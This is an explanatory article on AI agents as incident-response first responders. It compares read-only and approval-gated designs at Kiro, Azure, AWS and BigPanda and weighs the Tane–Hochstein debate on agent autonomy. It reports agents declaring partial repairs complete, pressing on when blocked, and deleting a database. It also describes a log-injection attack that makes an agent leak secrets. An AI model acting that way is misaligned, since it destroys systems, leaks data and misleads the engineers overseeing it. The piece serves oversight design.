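A week earlier, an alarm on another new model had looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent matched the errors to records of which servers had handled each request, and found that 96.5% came from two of the team's isolated groups of servers. The other groups had no errors, so the agent presumably couldn't match the remaining 3.5% to any group. A general shortage should have affected every group. The agent then checked whether the groups had uneven quotas, which exposed a hidden bug in a system that the service depends on. If it had stopped at the first plausible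 cause, as agents often did in SREGym, it might have recommended more capacity everywhere.

Both examples are successes that the agent's maker chose to publish, and the 13-minute figure measures speed, not accuracy. To estimate accuracy, a team would have to compare a long run of diagnoses with the causes engineers later confirmed. It would also have to recheck some of the alarms the agent dismissed, because nobody normally investigates those again.

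### What the agent can read and change

According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. The agent has read-only credentials for the team's AWS accounts, so it can't use them to restart a server or delete a database, even if its diagnosis is wrong. It also has tools for tickets, code review, deployment pipelines and Slack, and many of the other 3.1% of calls probably send messages or make updates with those tools.

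The credentials protect the system more than the percentage of reads suggests. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with one request. If an agent made 999 harmless reads before a request like that, 99.9% of its calls would be reads.

Kiro's permission system is one way to control the remaining calls. Each rule denies an action, requires the user's approval for it, or allows it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies, according to Kiro's documentation. A subagent has to satisfy both its own rules and those of the session that started it, so an agent can't get around a ban by delegating the task.

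Reading also carries some risk. *AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026) describes an attack in which someone makes an application write a malicious command to its log. An agent that reads the log during an incident may follow the command and leak passwords or customer data. Read-only credentials would protect the servers, but an agent that can read secrets and post messages could still leak those secrets.

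The Kiro agent's memory also needs protection, because a false lesson would spread as quickly as a useful one. The team stores each correction from an engineer and includes it in every later session. The agent also drafts playbooks for new kinds of incident, which engineers review. It has 107 playbooks and loads one only when a ticket matches. Somarouthu admits that the system for collecting lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

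When a decision is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three developers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. The models could still make the same mistake if they all rely on evidence that the same agent collected. The Kiro team also keeps a shared record of escalations so that only the first agent to report an incident can file a ticket with the team responsible.

### Permission modes in other products

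Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can make repairs itself. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes for the agent. In Review, it proposes an action and waits for approval. In Autonomous, it acts and then reports what it did. Incident plans start in Review, and a global setting, which also starts at Review, limits which modes each plan can use. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for incidents in test environments.

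Engineers may have little information when they decide whether to approve the agent's action. In the documentation's sample request, the agent reports that a production service is slow because of high memory usage, and proposes a restart that may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The request doesn't explain why memory usage is high. If a new release is leaking memory, the restart will hide the leak for a while, as a restart did in the ticket shop. In the sample for Autonomous mode, the agent restarts a test service and reports that "Memory usage is now normal", which would also be true just after a restart that didn't fix the underlying problem.

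Azure treats permissions separately from modes. If the agent lacks access, it can ask to borrow the user's temporarily. A tired engineer could approve a bad repair and then lend the agent access that the team had withheld.

AWS's Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, became able to make changes on 25 August 2026, according to Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026). AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes a set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations", and customers can limit which actions the agent may take in each account. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, and runs nothing until someone approves. Each decision in AWS's *ApprovalAction* identifies the paused command it applies to, so approving one command should not approve the next.

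Unlike STRATUS, AWS's agent gives the engineer an undo plan to review before anything changes. It also confirms afterwards that the issue is resolved, but that check is not independent.

BigPanda's L1 Agent sorts incidents and sends them to the right team. When customers set it up themselves, every capability starts in its most cautious mode, according to BigPanda's *Manage incidents with the L1 Agent*.

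| Agent | What it does at first | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro team's agent | Investigates each ticket with read-only AWS access | What to do about the diagnosis |
| Azure SRE Agent | Investigates and proposes a repair | Whether to run the repair |
| AWS Ops Agent | Investigates and proposes a repair with rollback steps | Whether to run the repair |
| BigPanda L1 Agent | Waits until someone triggers it, then makes suggestions | Whether to accept each suggestion |

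Papapanagiotou (2025) proposes that any change require a dry run, a stated reason, a link to the ticket and confirmation by a person. At DataTalks.Club, a dry run would have listed the live database.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then automate the ones they consistently approve. This is a sensible start, but consistent approval may only mean that nobody reads the requests. Even a good record can mislead, because a repair that does harm one time in ten has about a 4% chance of running 30 times in a row without doing any, and a quiet month won't show how it behaves at peak traffic. Before automating a repair, a team should check the results of past runs and consider the worst damage the repair could do.

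### Tane's case for agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues for giving agents much more responsibility. He is building a company, Polylane, on this idea. He argues that on-call work exists to ration human attention. Teams set alert thresholds high because an alert may wake someone, so they ignore small changes that later become outages. Most alerts only need someone to read the data and decide that nothing is seriously wrong. If an agent can do that at almost no cost, a team can run thousands of checks where it now runs 50.

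Tane also thinks the current arrangement can't last. Agents write code much faster than people can investigate the failures it causes, so investigation increasingly limits how fast a team can work.

In Tane's design, the agent closes false alarms and records its reasons. For a real incident, it tests several hypotheses in parallel, then either runs an automatic fix or proposes a code change with the evidence attached. It pages an engineer only if it can't solve the problem. A person still approves code changes, but automatic fixes don't need approval. Tane would also have agents check each code change before release, for example to see whether it would lock a database table that customers are using.

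Some companies already use parts of this approach. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder for failures in the company's build and test systems. At 10 p.m. one night, a colleague told the engineer on call that about 44 tests were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. That search would once have meant an hour of work. LaunchDarkly uses three agents with separate, narrow jobs to handle alerts and failed deployments. Both companies describe their own systems, and a failure in a test system is usually less urgent than one that customers notice.

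More checks also create more chances for unnecessary repairs. Suppose an agent makes an unnecessary change in response to 1% of harmless alerts. With 50 such alerts a month, that is one change every two months. With 5,000, it is 50 a month. If changes need approval, engineers have to pick out the unnecessary ones from the useful ones. An agent that only investigates doesn't make these changes.

### Hochstein's reply

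Hochstein replied to Tane the next day. He regards an SRE agent as a control system because it takes actions to keep another system healthy. Under Ashby's law, a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. In principle, an agent's complexity therefore lets it repair many kinds of failure, but it also makes the combined system harder for people to understand when something goes wrong. Hochstein points to the crashes of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, in which the unexpected behaviour of automated controls played a part.

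Hochstein also warns that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways that no colleague would consider. He cites as an example an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers can usually predict what their colleagues will do, which helps during an outage. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, because their behaviour will grow more complex without becoming more human. He fears an incident in which engineers might have to fight agents that keep applying failed repairs.

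Tane and Hochstein agree that agents will handle many incidents well, but they disagree about whether an agent will recognise an incident it can't handle. Tane's design depends on the agent recognising this, since it decides when to page a person. Hochstein has good reason to worry, given the evidence so far. In *Incident-Arena*, agents usually declared partial repairs complete, and agents blocked on coding tasks often carried on after finding evidence that they needed help. An explicit tool for escalating made this much rarer, so better design can solve much of the problem.

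Hochstein's argument applies less strongly to agents that only investigate. His aircraft examples involve automation that could act, and the incident he predicts requires an agent that is allowed to make repairs. The Kiro team has adopted the first half of Tane's proposal by having an agent respond to each ticket before a person does. That agent has read-only access to AWS, so it can't repeatedly apply bad repairs there.

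Waiting for an engineer can delay repairs. If the agent could have made a safe repair immediately, but an engineer takes ten minutes to wake up and read the diagnosis, an outage that costs $10,000 a minute costs an extra $100,000. A team that avoids this cost by giving its agent more freedom shouldn't let the agent alone decide when to call for help. A separate program could page an engineer after two failed repairs, or whenever customers' requests have been failing for five minutes. The engineer also needs a way to withdraw the agent's credentials at once.

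Tane suggests a simple trial. A team gives an agent read access and the team's noisiest alert, has it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks, and counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent didn't. Engineers who have just read a confident diagnosis may simply accept it, so it would be better for them to write their own first in some of the cases. Using the noisiest alert also makes the trial too easy to pass. If 95% of its warnings are false, an agent that calls every warning false will be right 95% of the time but miss every real incident.

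### How much protection human approval provides

Human approval prevents harm only if the approver rejects bad proposals. Budichenko argues that this safeguard doesn't work because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions". This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measured rate, but it fits Grigorev's decision to let the deletion run at DataTalks.Club.

The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people read an agent's proposals. If an agent makes 100 proposals, ten of them harmful, and the approvers never reject a good one, the approval rate is 90% when they catch every harmful proposal and 100% when they catch none.

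| Approver | Harmful proposals rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 92% |
| Distracted | 2 of 10 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 100% |

If the agent improves and only one proposal in 100 is harmful, all three approvers will have rates between 99% and 100%. The team can't tell them apart by those rates, so it would need to count the harmful proposals that were approved. It could also run drills on a copy of the system, include some proposals it knows are bad, and count how many the engineers reject.

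The value of waiting for approval depends on the share of harmful fixes the approver catches. In the earlier example of a hurried check, catching 80% of them justified a wait of 4.8 minutes. An approver who catches only 20% justifies a wait of 1.2 minutes. The delay from waking such an approver would probably do more harm than the approver prevents. Automatic gates may work better for minor, reversible repairs, which would leave engineers more attention for the dangerous ones.

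An engineer who has just woken up may also know little about the incident beyond what the agent has written. Somarouthu points out that a human investigation would not have started by then, so the report gives the engineer a considerable head start. Somarouthu's agent links each claim to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check the evidence quickly. But the engineer can't tell from a link what the query left out. When Claude monitored a release by searching for only one type of error, the search was accurate but could not find other types. A report should therefore also list what the agent has not checked, the best evidence against its diagnosis, and what is likely to happen if nobody acts.

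Over time, approvers may lose the skill to judge the proposals. *Avoiding the ironies of automation*, an article from the incident-management company incident.io, draws on an argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge to explain how this could happen. Engineers learn by dealing with surprising failures and discussing what to do. If automation handles most incidents, they get less practice, and their skills may have faded by the time the automation fails. The article is still optimistic about AI in incident response.

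For example, six engineers who share 240 incidents a year handle 40 each. If an agent resolves 95% of them, each engineer is left with two, which are likely to be among the hardest. The Kiro team's engineers stay involved by correcting the agent and reviewing its playbooks, but reading a finished diagnosis gives them less practice than finding the cause themselves. A team could have engineers investigate some incidents and write their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's. During a serious outage, a second engineer could read the agent's diagnosis meanwhile so that the exercise doesn't delay the repair.
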